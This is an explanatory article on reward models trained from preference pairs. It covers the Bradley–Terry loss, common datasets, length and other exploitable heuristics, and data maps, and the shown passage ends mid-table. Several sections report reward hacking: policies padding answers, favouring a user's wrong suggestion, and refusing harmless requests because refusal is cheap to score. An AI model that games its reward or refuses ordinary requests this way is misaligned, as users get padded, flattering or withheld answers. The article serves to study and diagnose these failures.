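# Detecting exploitable heuristics in preference datasets used to train reward models

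## Preference pairs, reward models and how they are trained

A reward model is a neural network that takes in a prompt and a response and returns one number, the reward, which should be higher for responses people would like better. It is used in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard way of turning a language model that only continues text into an assistant. The language model writes responses, the reward model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring kind more likely. The reward model stands in for human graders, who could not grade responses fast enough for this training. It learns to score from a preference dataset, in which a person or another model has compared pairs of responses to the same prompt and marked one in each pair as better.

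Most of these datasets do not record the reason for each choice. A reward model can therefore learn to reward any feature that distinguishes the chosen responses from the rejected ones, whether or not people care about it. Length is the best-known example. Researchers have built several methods for finding such features and for finding pairs whose labels a model cannot predict consistently. Nearly all of these methods start from quantities that ordinary reward-model training produces, so this section describes that training first.

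### One pair, from collection to training

A preference pair consists of a prompt and two responses, one labelled "chosen" and the other "rejected". For example, suppose someone asks a chatbot how to get red wine out of a cotton shirt. Response A suggests cold water, salt and a wash. Response B describes fabric types at length before recommending bleach. If the person picks A, then A is the chosen response.

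Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, collected pairs in much this way at the AI company Anthropic. Crowdworkers wrote messages to a language model, saw two replies at each turn, and picked the more helpful and honest one, largely by their own idea of what "helpful" meant. They could also state how strong their preference was. Bai and colleagues dropped the comparisons with the weakest preferences, gave all the others equal weight and included no ties. In the wine-stain case, the data would therefore show only that a crowdworker preferred A to B, whether they moderately preferred A or thought B would ruin the shirt.

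Some developers collect several pairs at once by having labelers rank more than two responses. For OpenAI's InstructGPT, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, had labelers rank between four and nine responses to a prompt. A ranking of K responses contains K(K−1)/2 pairs, so four responses give 6 pairs and nine give 36. The pairs from one ranking are not independent opinions. When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, the reward model overfitted in a single pass, because each response appeared in K−1 pairs. They fixed the problem by processing all the pairs from one prompt together.

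The reward model starts as a language model. Ouyang and colleagues took one they had already fine-tuned on example answers, removed its final layer (which turns the network's internal state into scores for the next word), and trained the network to output a single number instead.

### The Bradley–Terry model and its loss

To learn from pairs, the network needs a rule that connects two rewards with one choice. Almost everyone uses the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. Write r(x, y) for the reward of response y to prompt x. The margin m is the reward of the chosen response minus the reward of the rejected one:

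m = r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected)

The model then puts the probability that the chosen response wins at

P(chosen beats rejected) = σ(m) = 1 / (1 + e^(−m)).

The logistic function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (Shen, Sharma and Qin, 2024) gives the equivalent inverse form, in which the margin m is the logarithm of the odds, log(P / (1 − P)). Training adjusts the network to make the recorded choices as probable as possible by minimising the average of the loss −log σ(m) over all pairs.

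Say the network gives response A a reward of 1.5 and response B a reward of −0.5. The margin is 2. Here are the results for that margin and two others, with natural logarithms:

| Margin | Probability of the recorded choice | Loss | Fall in loss per unit of extra margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.881 | 0.127 | 0.119 |
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.693 | 0.500 |
| −2 | 0.119 | 2.127 | 0.881 |

The last column, 1 − P, determines how strongly each pair affects the network's training update. A pair contributes little if the network already agrees with its label by a wide margin, and more than seven times as much if the network ranks the two responses in the opposite order, even when the label is wrong.

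Only differences in reward enter the formula. Rewards of 101.5 and 99.5 give the same margin as 1.5 and −0.5, and so the same probability and loss. Adding a constant to all the rewards for a prompt leaves the loss unchanged, even if the constant differs between prompts. A reward of 3 therefore means nothing on its own, and the data give no basis for comparing the reward of a wine-stain answer with that of a poem. Ouyang and colleagues set the level by convention, shifting the rewards so that answers written by their labelers averaged zero.

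Swapping the label reverses the sign of the margin, and since σ(−m) = 1 − σ(m), a probability of p becomes 1 − p. If the person had picked the bleach, the same two rewards would give the recorded choice a probability of 0.119 instead of 0.881, and the loss would rise by exactly the original margin, from 0.127 to 2.127.

This symmetry also determines what the network would learn if many people judged the same pair. If a share q of them chose A, the average loss would be lowest when the reward of A exceeded that of B by log(q / (1 − q)). For a 70 to 30 split, this margin is 0.85, which gives a predicted probability of 0.7 that A is preferred. With a single recorded choice, the loss keeps falling however large the margin gets, and only similar pairs with the opposite label can limit the margin.

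Shen and colleagues tried something similar, swapping the labels of 30% of the pairs in four datasets and training reward models of several sizes on them. The models kept between 79% and 95% of their peak accuracy (the share of held-out pairs with a positive margin). Shen and colleagues conclude that all four datasets tolerate noise extremely well. That seems generous at the lower end of the range, because a model that falls from 70% accuracy to pure guessing still keeps 71% of its former accuracy. The predicted probabilities did gather around 0.5 as the share of swapped labels grew, roughly as one would expect from the arithmetic of mixed labels.

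On ordinary data, a reward model's predicted probabilities can be fairly well calibrated. Bai and colleagues grouped pairs by the size of the reward difference, Δ, and measured how often crowdworkers had picked the higher-scoring response. For a model trained only on helpfulness data, the frequencies lay very close to the curve 1/(1 + e^(−Δ)), while a model trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness data was slightly under-confident. Accuracy is more modest. The reward models of Ouyang and colleagues predicted 72.4% of the choices made by labelers whose data was used in training, and 69.6% of those made by other labelers.

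### From the reward to the language model

Once trained, the reward model steers a language model, which in this role goes by the name of policy. The policy writes a response to a prompt, the reward model scores it, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm, usually proximal policy optimisation (PPO), alters the policy so that responses with high scores become more frequent. Developers subtract a penalty for straying from the starting model π₀, so that the quantity to maximise is, on average,

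r(x, y) − β · log( π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) ).

The policy that maximises this penalised objective gives each response its original probability multiplied by e^(r/β), up to a constant for the prompt, so small errors in the reward can have large effects. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) used a penalty weight β of 0.04. If the reward model overrates one of two equally good responses by 0.1, the predicted probability that it is preferred rises only from 50% to 52.5%. With that β, however, the optimal policy makes the overrated response e^2.5, or about 12, times as likely relative to the other. Real training runs stop well short of this optimum, but they move towards it for every response that shares the overrated feature. Singhal and colleagues found an example in question-answering data, where nearly all the gain in reward came from longer answers. *What do Reward Models Memorize?*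 (Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova, 2026) uses the common name for this outcome, reward hacking, in which the policy's output scores higher and higher without becoming more useful.

The effect does not require reinforcement learning. In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) also had a model write up to 64 answers to a question and kept the one the reward model scored highest. People preferred that answer to a single answer from the same model 68% of the time, so the scores were clearly useful. But choosing the highest of 64 scores favours answers that the reward model overrates as well as good ones.

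Bai and colleagues measured how reward model errors accumulate during policy training. They split their data in half, trained a separate reward model on each half, and optimised a policy against the first model while scoring its output with the second. The two scores stayed close up to about 150,000 training samples, after which the first model gave the policy's responses a higher average reward than the second did. The test is lenient because it can only expose errors specific to one half of the data. If both halves contain the same misleading pattern, both reward models can learn it, and their scores will rise together.

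### Where the labels come from

The same few datasets recur in research on reward models, and they differ most in who or what produced the label.

Paid workers labelled two of them. For WebGPT, a version of GPT-3 that could browse the web, Nakano and colleagues had people compare two model-written answers to a question, nearly always one from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five". The answers included quoted references so that workers could judge their accuracy without separate research. Workers could also rate two answers equally good. Training then counted the pair as half a win for each answer, so the loss was lowest when the reward model gave both the same score. The other dataset, Anthropic's HH ("helpful and harmless"), came from the crowdwork described above. For its harmlessness part, workers tried to provoke the model and picked the *more* harmful reply, so developers who want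 a harmless assistant have to reverse the labels. Researchers often use only the base portion, which has 44,000 helpfulness and 42,000 harmlessness comparisons.

Votes on public forums are a cheaper source. Singhal and colleagues used pairs of technical answers from Stack Exchange, counting the answer with more upvotes as chosen. The Stanford Human Preferences dataset (SHP), which *Data Checklist* (Zhang, Behzad and colleagues, 2024) examined, applies the same idea to Reddit comments in 18 subject areas. It also considers which comment came first, because an older comment has had longer to collect votes. Such labels combine the votes of many readers, but none of those readers may have compared the two texts, and the label records only which text got more votes.

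Two datasets use no human annotators. *RLCD* (2023), short for reinforcement learning from contrastive distillation, gives one model two versions of a prompt, the first encouraging the desired quality and the second discouraging it, for example by asking for unhelpful output. The response to the first version is labelled as chosen, and nobody scores either response. When the model answers well despite the bad prompt, the label is wrong and the procedure has no step to catch the error. *UltraFeedback* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) draws four responses to each of 63,967 instructions from a pool of 17 models, and has GPT-4 score every response from 1 to 5 for instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. The pool includes strong and weak models from the same families so that a family's writing style would not correlate with quality. However, any habit GPT-4 has as a judge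 can affect the whole dataset.

In the remaining two datasets, the people who talk to the models also judge them. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 participants from 75 countries. Participants started conversations on topics they chose and rated up to four replies from different models on a slider, which recorded a score from 1 to 100 that they did not see. Kirk and colleagues instructed the models to keep their replies to 50 words or fewer, partly so that length would not sway the ratings. For Community Alignment, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, had 3,603 annotators in five countries pick the best of four responses, some to preset prompts and some to prompts the annotators wrote. Independent samples from current models tend to express similar values, and a reward model cannot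 learn a preference along a dimension on which the responses never differ. Zhang, Milli and colleagues therefore had one model write several responses at once and instructed it to represent diverse values across them.

| Dataset | Source of the label | Size | Count given by |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT comparisons | Paid labelers | 19,578 pairs | Cui and colleagues |
| Stack Exchange | Upvotes | 100,000 pairs used | Singhal and colleagues |
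| SHP | Upvotes | 385,000 pairs | Zhang, Behzad and colleagues |
| Anthropic HH | Crowdworkers | 169,352 pairs | Zhang, Milli and colleagues |
| RLCD | The prompt behind each response | 40,000 pairs used | Singhal and colleagues |
| UltraFeedback | GPT-4 scores | 340,025 pairs | Cui and colleagues |
| PRISM | Users' slider ratings | 57,900 pairs | Verhoeven and colleagues |
| Community Alignment | Annotators' choices | 233,319 choices among four | Zhang, Milli and colleagues |

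The size of a preference dataset depends on how pairs are counted. A choice among four responses yields three pairs, each matching the winner with one of the others. Verhoeven and colleagues therefore get 137,000 pairs from about 45,800 conversation turns in the English part of Community Alignment. One version of UltraFeedback has 64,000 pairs, about one for each instruction.

Hardly any of these datasets record more than one person's judgment of the same responses. HH and PRISM have one annotator per prompt, but people often disagree about which response is better. Ouyang et al.'s labelers agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, and Anthropic's researchers agreed with their crowdworkers only about 63% of the time. A pair for which everyone would prefer response A can enter the training data in the same form as a pair for which six in ten people would. Community Alignment is a partial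 exception, with 2,582 prompts for which at least ten annotators judged the same set of responses.

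## When a feature of a response is an exploitable heuristic

Longer responses win more often than shorter ones in several preference datasets, and one would hope that accurate responses win more often than inaccurate ones. Nobody wants a reward model to ignore accuracy, so a feature is not a problem merely because it predicts the labels. A rule such as "prefer the longer response" causes trouble when three conditions hold together:

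- The feature is *predictive*: picking the response with more of it matches the labels better than chance.
- The feature is *over-weighted*: the reward model relies on it more than people's judgements warrant.
- The feature is *cheap*: a policy can raise it without giving a better response.

A heuristic is a simple rule on a predictive surface feature. An exploitable heuristic is one whose feature is also over-weighted and cheap.

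Predictiveness is easy to measure. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, treat a feature as a function φ(x, y) that gives a number for some interpretable attribute of a response, such as its length. The accuracy of the heuristic is then the share of pairs in which φ is higher for the chosen response. To measure reliance, they approximate the reward by a weighted sum of several features:

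r(x, y) ≈ g₁φ₁(x, y) + g₂φ₂(x, y) + …

Linear regression gives the weights, and g₁ is how much the model relies on feature 1 after controlling for the other features. The weights depend on both the reward model and the responses in the regression, so the same model can rely heavily on length in one set of responses and hardly at all in another.

Neither number shows how much weight people's judgements would justify giving the feature. Finding out would require changing the feature, leaving the rest of the response alone, and measuring how much people's preferences change. Researchers approximate this with rewritten responses. For example, *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens* (Kim, Oh and Lee) generates pairs meant to separate content quality from verbosity.

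### Each condition without the others

On a programming forum, code that runs presumably gets more upvotes than code that fails. Whether code runs is not an exploitable heuristic, though, because a reward model is right to reward working code, and a policy can produce more of it only by giving better answers.

Over-weighting can occur on its own because a reward model starts out as a language model and may bring habits from its earlier training. Suppose both responses in every training pair get their sums right. Correct arithmetic then doesn't help predict the labels, but the model might still give it more weight than people do. A policy could raise this feature only by getting more sums right. Singhal and colleagues found evidence that a reward model can still rely on a feature after it stops predicting the labels. They removed RLCD pairs until length no longer favoured either response,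 but the rewards from a model trained on the remaining pairs still correlated with length at 0.62, compared with 0.67 before.

A policy can repeat itself at will, but it would gain nothing by doing so with a judge like the one Hu, Song and colleagues (2024) tested in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*. They had GPT-4 compare its own answers with versions that contained three copies of the same text, and the tripled versions won less than half the time.

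### Four neighbouring terms

An annotation artefact is a pattern that the collection procedure leaves in the data. In RLCD, for instance, any systematic difference between the outputs of the two prompts predicts the label, even if the difference doesn't matter to a reader. Finding an artefact shows that a feature predicts the label, but the reward model may still ignore that feature.

Lamparth and colleagues call a feature spurious if it makes no difference to the expected true reward, given the prompt and the response's other features. They acknowledge that length may count as relevant under this definition, because it carries some information about quality. An exploitable heuristic therefore need not be spurious, since a feature can have some value to people and still earn far more reward than that value justifies.

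A feature reflects a legitimate preference when people value it and the reward model gives it about the same weight they do. Someone can reasonably prefer short answers, and a reward model that learns this preference from their choices is accurate.

Reward hacking happens during policy training, whereas an exploitable heuristic is present in the reward model before any policy trains on it. The heuristic may do no harm if the policy never learns to exploit it. Reward hacking can also exploit errors that nobody could state as a simple rule.

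The heuristic a policy exploits depends partly on what else the reward lets it exploit. Lamparth and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method that compares several responses to the same prompt. Without a length penalty, the policy's expressed confidence and factual accuracy did not change. When they subtracted a penalty proportional to length, the responses got shorter as intended, but the policy became overconfident and did worse on open-ended trivia questions. Its score on a multiple-choice exam did not change. A list of exploitable heuristics made before the penalty was added could therefore have missed the one the policy exploited afterwards.

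### Length in the early open reward models

Length is the standard example of an exploitable heuristic, largely because of experiments that Singhal and colleagues published in 2023 and revised in 2024. They used Llama-7B, a small model by current standards, so the figures below are dated. The experiments are still the clearest demonstration of how one feature can meet the definition.

| | WebGPT | Stack Exchange | RLCD |
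|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of "choose the longer response" | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Accuracy of the reward model | 61.5% | 70% | 80% |
| Correlation of reward with length | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Mean length before and after PPO, in tokens | 100 → 230 | 203 → 257 | 59 → 94 |
| Share of reward gain unrelated to length | 2.0% | 53.4% | 27.2% |
| Win rate after PPO on the learned reward | 58% | 58% | 63% |
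| Win rate after PPO on the length-only reward | 56% | 59% | 64% |

Tokens are the word fragments that a language model reads and writes. Win rates are against the starting model.

The correlations are calculated across eight responses to the same prompt, then averaged over prompts. A correlation of 0.72 means that a linear function of length would account for about half of the variance in reward (0.72² ≈ 0.52). Length predicts the preference labels least well in WebGPT, yet its correlation with reward is strongest there. Singhal and colleagues traced the pattern to a minority of easy pairs by following the model's predictions during training.

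These two sets of numbers alone don't prove over-weighting. A reward model could learn only which of two WebGPT responses is longer, and weight that fact exactly as the labels justify. By the log-odds formula, it would give the longer response a bonus of log(0.557 / 0.443), or 0.23. Its predictions would be calibrated, even though its rewards would depend only on length.

Such a model would still be a bad target for a policy. The 55.7% figure describes responses that differ in many ways, and the longer one may have won because it explained more. Length is therefore fair evidence for guessing a label, but a reward for length favors longer responses whether or not they explain more. With the penalty weight of 0.04 that Singhal and colleagues used, a bonus of 0.23 for the longer of two otherwise equal responses would multiply its probability relative to the shorter one by about 300 under the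 optimal policy. People's judgements justify a length bonus in this setting only to the extent that people would still prefer the longer response with everything else equal.

#### Comparing responses of similar length

To find out how much of the gain in reward came from longer responses, Singhal and colleagues sorted the outputs into buckets 20 tokens wide. Within each bucket, they subtracted the starting model's average reward from the trained policy's. They then averaged these differences, weighting each bucket by its number of outputs, and divided the result by the overall gain in reward.

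Suppose, for example, that 80 of 100 outputs are short before training and 20 are long, with average rewards of 0 and 1. After training, 20 are short and 80 are long, with average rewards of 0.1 and 1. The overall average rises from 0.20 to 0.82, a gain of 0.62. But short outputs gain only 0.1 and long ones gain nothing. Each length bucket holds 100 outputs from before and after training combined, so the two buckets get equal weight and the average gain within them is 0.05. Only 8% of the improvement is unrelated to length, and the rest comes from moving outputs into the long bucket.

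On WebGPT, the overall gain was 0.82 and the gain within buckets was 0.02, or 2% of the total. That percentage may be unreliable because the trained policy's answers were so much longer than the starting model's that few buckets contained enough of both. Singhal and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis with a penalty weight of 0.12, which kept the policy closer to its starting point, and the share rose to 15.1%. The method also attributes to length the effects of anything that changes with it, including any extra information in longer answers. On Stack Exchange, just over half of the gain was unrelated to length, but the researchers note that the starting model's outputs were already close to the length limit.

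#### Training on length alone

Singhal and colleagues then discarded the learned reward model and trained policies on a formula:

reward = 1 − | length / L − 1 |

The target length L was 156 tokens for WebGPT, 250 for Stack Exchange and 120 for RLCD. On WebGPT, a response of 156 tokens received a reward of 1, while responses of 100 or 212 tokens received 0.64. The formula depends only on length, yet policies trained on it did about as well as those trained on the learned reward.

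The simulated judges, which used OpenAI models, may have been biased toward long answers, but that bias alone doesn't explain the results of the policy trained only on length. When Singhal and colleagues drew eight responses from the starting model and kept the longest, the answers on WebGPT averaged 141 tokens and won 48% of the time. The policy trained on length won 56% of the time with answers averaging only 118 tokens. Without the penalty for straying from the starting model, that policy's win rate fell to 53% on WebGPT and from 64% to 51% on RLCD. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the penalty discouraged repetitive filler, so the policy had to lengthen its answers by describing more.

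If they are right, some of the extra length did improve the answers, and the experiment is weaker evidence that length is an exploitable heuristic. It is still strong evidence that the learned reward models added almost nothing to the win rate beyond what measuring length could have provided. Their sample outputs also show both improvement and padding. When asked which mixture a magnet can separate, the starting model wrongly picked paper cups and plastic cups. The trained policy correctly picked iron and aluminium nails, then went on for several sentences about glass, cups, salt and sand.

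### What recent reward models reward

In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models. One dates from 2023 and is built on the older DeBERTa network. The other four are three Skywork models and one from the Allen Institute for AI. These four were near the top of a standard leaderboard, and their developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for long responses.

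For each of several school maths problems, Fein and colleagues prepared a correct solution of about 171 words, an incorrect one of about 184 words, and a verbose rewrite of the correct one averaging 477 words. They counted how often each reward model scored each version of the correct solution above the incorrect one. If verbosity made no difference, both versions would win equally often. The table also gives two correlations between reward and length, one across responses to many prompts and the other across 64 responses to the same prompt.

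| Reward model | Concise correct answer wins | Verbose correct answer wins | Correlation across prompts | Correlation within a prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% | 0.611 | 0.168 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | 0.465 | 0.088 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | 0.296 | 0.065 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | 0.267 | 0.134 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | 0.369 | −0.061 |

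DeBERTa's accuracy was close to chance when the two solutions had similar lengths, but it would have appeared competent on a benchmark whose correct answers happened to be longer. The four newer models erred in the opposite direction, and the accuracy of AllenAI's model fell by 25 percentage points when the correct solution was made wordy. Few people would choose a wrong answer to a school maths problem over a correct one of 477 words, though they may well dislike the length. For these models the exploitable heuristic, if there is one, is "prefer the shorter response".

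A policy gains from length only if longer responses to the same prompt score higher. Correlations across prompts do not establish this, because rewards for different prompts have no common zero point, and a correlation can arise merely because some prompts attract both long responses and high rewards. The correlations across prompts would suggest that the newer models still reward length, but their within-prompt correlations range from −0.061 to 0.134, far below the 0.55 to 0.72 of the Llama-7B models, although the prompts and responses were different. Even a within-prompt correlation near zero does not guarantee that length has no effect on reward. AllenAI's model has one of the smallest within-prompt correlations and the largest penalty for verbose rewrites, probably because the rewrites were much longer than any of the ordinary responses.

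Hedging is a clearer case of over-weighting, because Fein and colleagues could add a hedge without changing the answer. When they put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" in front of correct answers, the reward models' accuracy fell by an average of 22.6 points. Wrong answers also mostly scored lower with the hedge. On multiple-choice maths, Skywork-Llama-8B scored the hedged wrong answer above the same answer unhedged only 0.7% of the time. A policy can easily delete a hedge, and doing so makes a wrong answer worse.

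Agreement with the user may also be an exploitable heuristic. Fein and colleagues took questions that a reward model could answer correctly and added a wrong suggestion from the user. The wrong answer then scored higher than the correct one between 24% and 63% of the time, depending on the model. The order of the options in a multiple-choice question also affected the scores. DeBERTa strongly favoured the last option, while the newer models tended to favour the first over the last when the options appeared in running text.

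Fein and colleagues have weaker evidence on writing style. All five reward models gave somewhat higher scores to text that was more typical of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct than of the other language models in the comparison, with correlations from 0.18 to 0.37. They regard this as contamination of the reward. But they did not control for quality here, and text typical of a capable model may simply be better. So the style could be easy to imitate without the reward models over-weighting it.

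Newer training methods can still make policies wordy. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) reports that standard GRPO training doubled Qwen3-8B's average response length on a chat benchmark from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens. A modified method raised the model's score on the same benchmark from 77.2 to 92.8 while responses averaged 1,178 tokens, so a large improvement evidently did not require the extra length.

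### Hard cases

When a prompt asks for detail, a longer response is often better. Hu and colleagues found that a GPT-4 judge ranked detailed answers above ordinary ones and ordinary ones above concise ones, but marked down answers full of broad, unrelated detail. They conclude that length matters mainly because longer answers carry more information. However, in one of their examples, about whether a tweet was offensive, GPT-4 picked a verbose answer while human voters picked a concise one.

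The definition handles this case if one applies it to a feature and a kind of prompt together. Length can be over-weighted for a question about why garlic is spicy and correctly weighted for a request to explain photosynthesis thoroughly. *Beyond Excess and Deficiency* (Bu, Huo and colleagues, 2025) argues for much the same view and reports that the link between length and people's ratings varied from one Reddit forum to another. The paper also divides WebGPT pairs into "length-sensitive" and "length-neutral" ones. An ordinary reward model got 19% of the length-sensitive pairs and 64% of the length-neutral pairs wrong. Two methods of suppressing the effect of length lowered the error rate on length-neutral pairs to between 37% and 39%, but raised it on length-sensitive pairs to about 45%.

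That trade-off is real, but the labels "sensitive" and "neutral" overstate what the split measures. Bu and colleagues split the data by comparing the lengths of the chosen and rejected responses, so the split depends on which response was chosen, not on what the prompt asked for. A model that favours length will fail wherever the shorter response was chosen, whatever the reason for the choice.

Refusals are harder to classify, because whether a preference for them is an exploitable heuristic depends on what the annotators were judging. Singhal and colleagues trained a reward model on Anthropic's harmlessness data and found that its scores had a correlation with length of about −0.3. They consider this natural, since a short response that declines to answer will often be harmless. Rewarding a refusal is a legitimate preference when a user asks how to poison a neighbour, but refusing to explain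 how to get red wine out of a shirt is equally harmless and doesn't help the user at all.

Annotators who considered only harm would have no reason to mark that second refusal down. The reward model may not over-weight refusal relative to their judgements, but it does relative to what people want from an assistant overall, and refusing is about the easiest thing a policy can do. Whether a feature is over-weighted therefore depends on whose judgements the reward is supposed to represent, and on which question.

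Whether a list improves a response depends on the prompt. Numbered steps help someone follow a recipe, so a reward model should probably favour them there, but they would be a mistake in a message of condolence. The overall win rate of responses with lists cannot separate the two uses, especially if the dataset has many recipes and few condolences.

The nearest evidence concerns other kinds of formatting. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida, 2026) gives an example of two answers to why leaves change colour in autumn. One is short and correct, while the other has bold text, several paragraphs and an invented "autumn hormone". A reward model called FsfairX scored the false answer at −3.0312 and the true one at −3.0468. The margin of 0.0156 is equivalent to a 50.4% probability of preferring the false answer, so the model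 was close to indifferent between them, which is still a problem because it should prefer the true one.

Across a benchmark, FsfairX agreed with the label on 93% of pairs in which the better response had more paragraphs and on 76% of those in which it had fewer. For exclamation marks, the figures were 91% and 71%. Shinoda and colleagues report a similar drop for bold text, from 94% to 67%, but every model they tested scored either 66.67% or 100% on the pairs where the better response had less bold text, as would happen if there were only three such pairs. The comparison is also weak because the two groups contain different questions, and one group may be harder. A fairer test for lists would be to write the same answer as prose and as a list, then compare the change in reward with the change in people's preferences, separately for recipes and for condolences.

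## Data maps drawn from training dynamics

A reward model can finish training with the same margin on two preference pairs even if it ranked one correctly from the start and reversed its ranking of the other several times. A data map shows such differences across a whole dataset by plotting each training example as a point, whose position depends on the model's predictions for that example at several stages of training.

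*Dataset Cartography* (Swayamdipta, Schwartz and colleagues, 2020) introduced the method for classification tasks, where each example has one label from a fixed set. The paper uses the term "training dynamics" for the model's successive predictions. Training already produces most of these predictions, so making a map takes little more computation than training one model on the dataset.

### How to draw a map

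Training often passes over the dataset several times, and each pass is an epoch. At the end of every epoch, one records the probability p that the model gives to the example's recorded label, which in classification usually goes by the name of gold label. After E epochs, each example has E probabilities, p₁ to p_E, and three summaries of them:

confidence μ = (p₁ + … + p_E) / E

variability = √( [ (p₁ − μ)² + … + (p_E − μ)² ] / E )

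correctness = the share of epochs in which the model's top choice was the recorded label

"Confidence" here means the model's confidence in the recorded label, so it is near zero when the model assigns nearly all its probability to a different label.

The map plots variability on the horizontal axis and confidence on the vertical axis. Examples at the top left are *easy to learn* because the model consistently predicts their labels. Those at the bottom left are *hard to learn* because the model consistently predicts a different label. Those towards the right are *ambiguous*, meaning only that the model's probability for the label changed a lot during training. Variability is a standard deviation, so it doesn't depend on the order of the epochs. An example whose probability climbs from 0.3 to 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 has the same position on the map as one that goes 0.3, 0.9, 0.5, 0.7, so some "ambiguous"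 examples are ones the model learned late.

Arithmetic partly determines the map's shape. Because a probability p is at most 1, p² is at most p, so the variability of an example with confidence μ cannot exceed √(μ(1 − μ)). This limit is 0.5 at a confidence of 0.5 and 0.29 at a confidence of 0.91. All points therefore lie within a half-circle, and an example with very high or very low confidence cannot also have high variability.

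The regions have no fixed borders. Swayamdipta and colleagues ranked the examples by one measure and took the top third, so any dataset has a "most ambiguous third", even one with no flaws. Both measures were reasonably repeatable, with an average correlation of at least 0.75 across five training runs with different random seeds. Maps from weaker models had a similar overall shape, though individual examples could move from one region to another.

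### What the regions contained

Swayamdipta and colleagues drew maps for four datasets with RoBERTa-large, a language model from 2019. Two of the datasets, SNLI and MultiNLI, test natural language inference, in which the model decides whether the second of two sentences follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. WinoGrande has sentences with a blank and two candidates to fill it. In one, a man buys roses instead of carnations because the ___ were more beautiful.

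They then retrained the model from scratch on a third of each dataset, chosen from one region of the map, and tested it on held-out examples from the same dataset and on a harder test set from another source.

| Training data | WinoGrande | Other test | SNLI | Other test | MultiNLI | Other test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 79.7% | 86.0% | 92.0% | 61.8% | 90.2% | 65.0% |
| Random third | 73.3% | 85.6% | 91.3% | 60.4% | 89.8% | 64.6% |
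| Hardest third | 77.9% | 87.2% | 91.8% | 62.0% | 89.5% | 65.3% |
| Most ambiguous third | 78.7% | 87.6% | 92.2% | 63.5% | 90.1% | 66.9% |

Training on the most ambiguous third beat training on the full dataset by 1.6 to 1.9 points on every outside test. A question-answering dataset showed a similar gain of 2.2 points. The WinoGrande gain would mean little alone, because the outside test had only 424 questions and 1.6 points is about seven of them. The same ordering across all four datasets is more convincing. Training on the easiest third of WinoGrande gave 69.4% and 83.9% on the two tests, both worse than training on a random third. Selecting data this way doesn't save computation, because one has to train on the full dataset to find the ambiguous third.

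When trained on only the most ambiguous 17% of WinoGrande or less, the model stayed at chance level however often the researchers restarted it, although random subsets of the same size worked. Replacing a tenth of the 17% subset with easy examples fixed the problem. Easy examples evidently help training get started, even if a model gains little from having more of them.

The value of hard examples seems to depend on the model. *Evaluating and Crafting Datasets Effective for Deep Learning With Data Maps* (Bishnu and Gondoputro, 2022), a small student project, repeated the SNLI experiment with DistilRoBERTa, a smaller version of RoBERTa. Training on the ambiguous third again gave nearly the same test accuracy as training on the full dataset (88.9% against 89.8%). Training on the hardest third gave only 58.6%, whereas RoBERTa-large had scored 91.8% with its own hardest third. Bishnu and Gondoputro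 found several wrong labels among the hard examples and suspect that these contributed to the low accuracy.

#### Finding wrong labels

Swayamdipta and colleagues tested whether low confidence indicates a label error by flipping the labels of 1% of WinoGrande's training examples, about 400 of them. They chose only examples from the easy region, to avoid flipping wrong labels to correct ones. After retraining, the flipped examples had much lower confidence and, in some cases, higher variability. A simple classifier separated flipped examples from clean ones perfectly using confidence alone, but using variability alone its F1 score, which combines missed errors and false alarms, was 70%. This was an easy test, because an example that was easy for the model is bound to stand out when its label is flipped.

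The same classifier gave more useful evidence on the original data. It marked 31 of WinoGrande's 40,000 examples as errors, and 15,000 of about 500,000 in SNLI. Two of the researchers relabelled samples without seeing either the recorded label or the classifier's output. In SNLI, 76% of the flagged examples were mislabelled or too ambiguous to label, compared with 4% of the others. For WinoGrande, the figures were 67% and 13%. In one of the SNLI errors, "the pedestrians are outside" was labelled as contradicting a sentence about pedestrians walking down a street.

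#### Human disagreement

Swayamdipta and colleagues compared the map with human disagreement using SNLI's development set, which has five annotators per example. They checked how often each annotator's label matched the majority of the other four. Agreement was high where the model's confidence was high, and often low where confidence was low. After accounting for confidence, variability added little information about whether people agreed. The development set excludes examples on which no label had a majority, so it lacks the most contested ones.

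In SNLI, variability during training was a poor guide to whether people disagreed, so calling the right-hand side of a data map "ambiguous" can mislead. Swayamdipta and colleagues instead interpret variability as the model's own uncertainty. They write that it captures this exactly, but their evidence supports a weaker claim. Variability had a correlation of about 0.39 with a standard estimate of model uncertainty, which repeats a prediction while randomly switching off parts of the network. The two measures therefore share roughly 15% of their variance.

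### Data maps for preference pairs

A preference pair has only two possible labels, and the Bradley–Terry model already supplies a probability for the recorded one. To map a pair, one takes its margin m at each checkpoint (a saved state of the network), converts it to a probability with σ(m), and applies the same formulas. Here are four invented pairs:

| Pair | Margins | Probabilities | Confidence | Variability | Correctness |
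|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 2.0, 2.2, 2.4, 2.6 | 0.88, 0.90, 0.92, 0.93 | 0.91 | 0.02 | 4 of 4 |
| Unstable | −0.8, 0.6, −0.4, 0.9 | 0.31, 0.65, 0.40, 0.71 | 0.52 | 0.17 | 2 of 4 |
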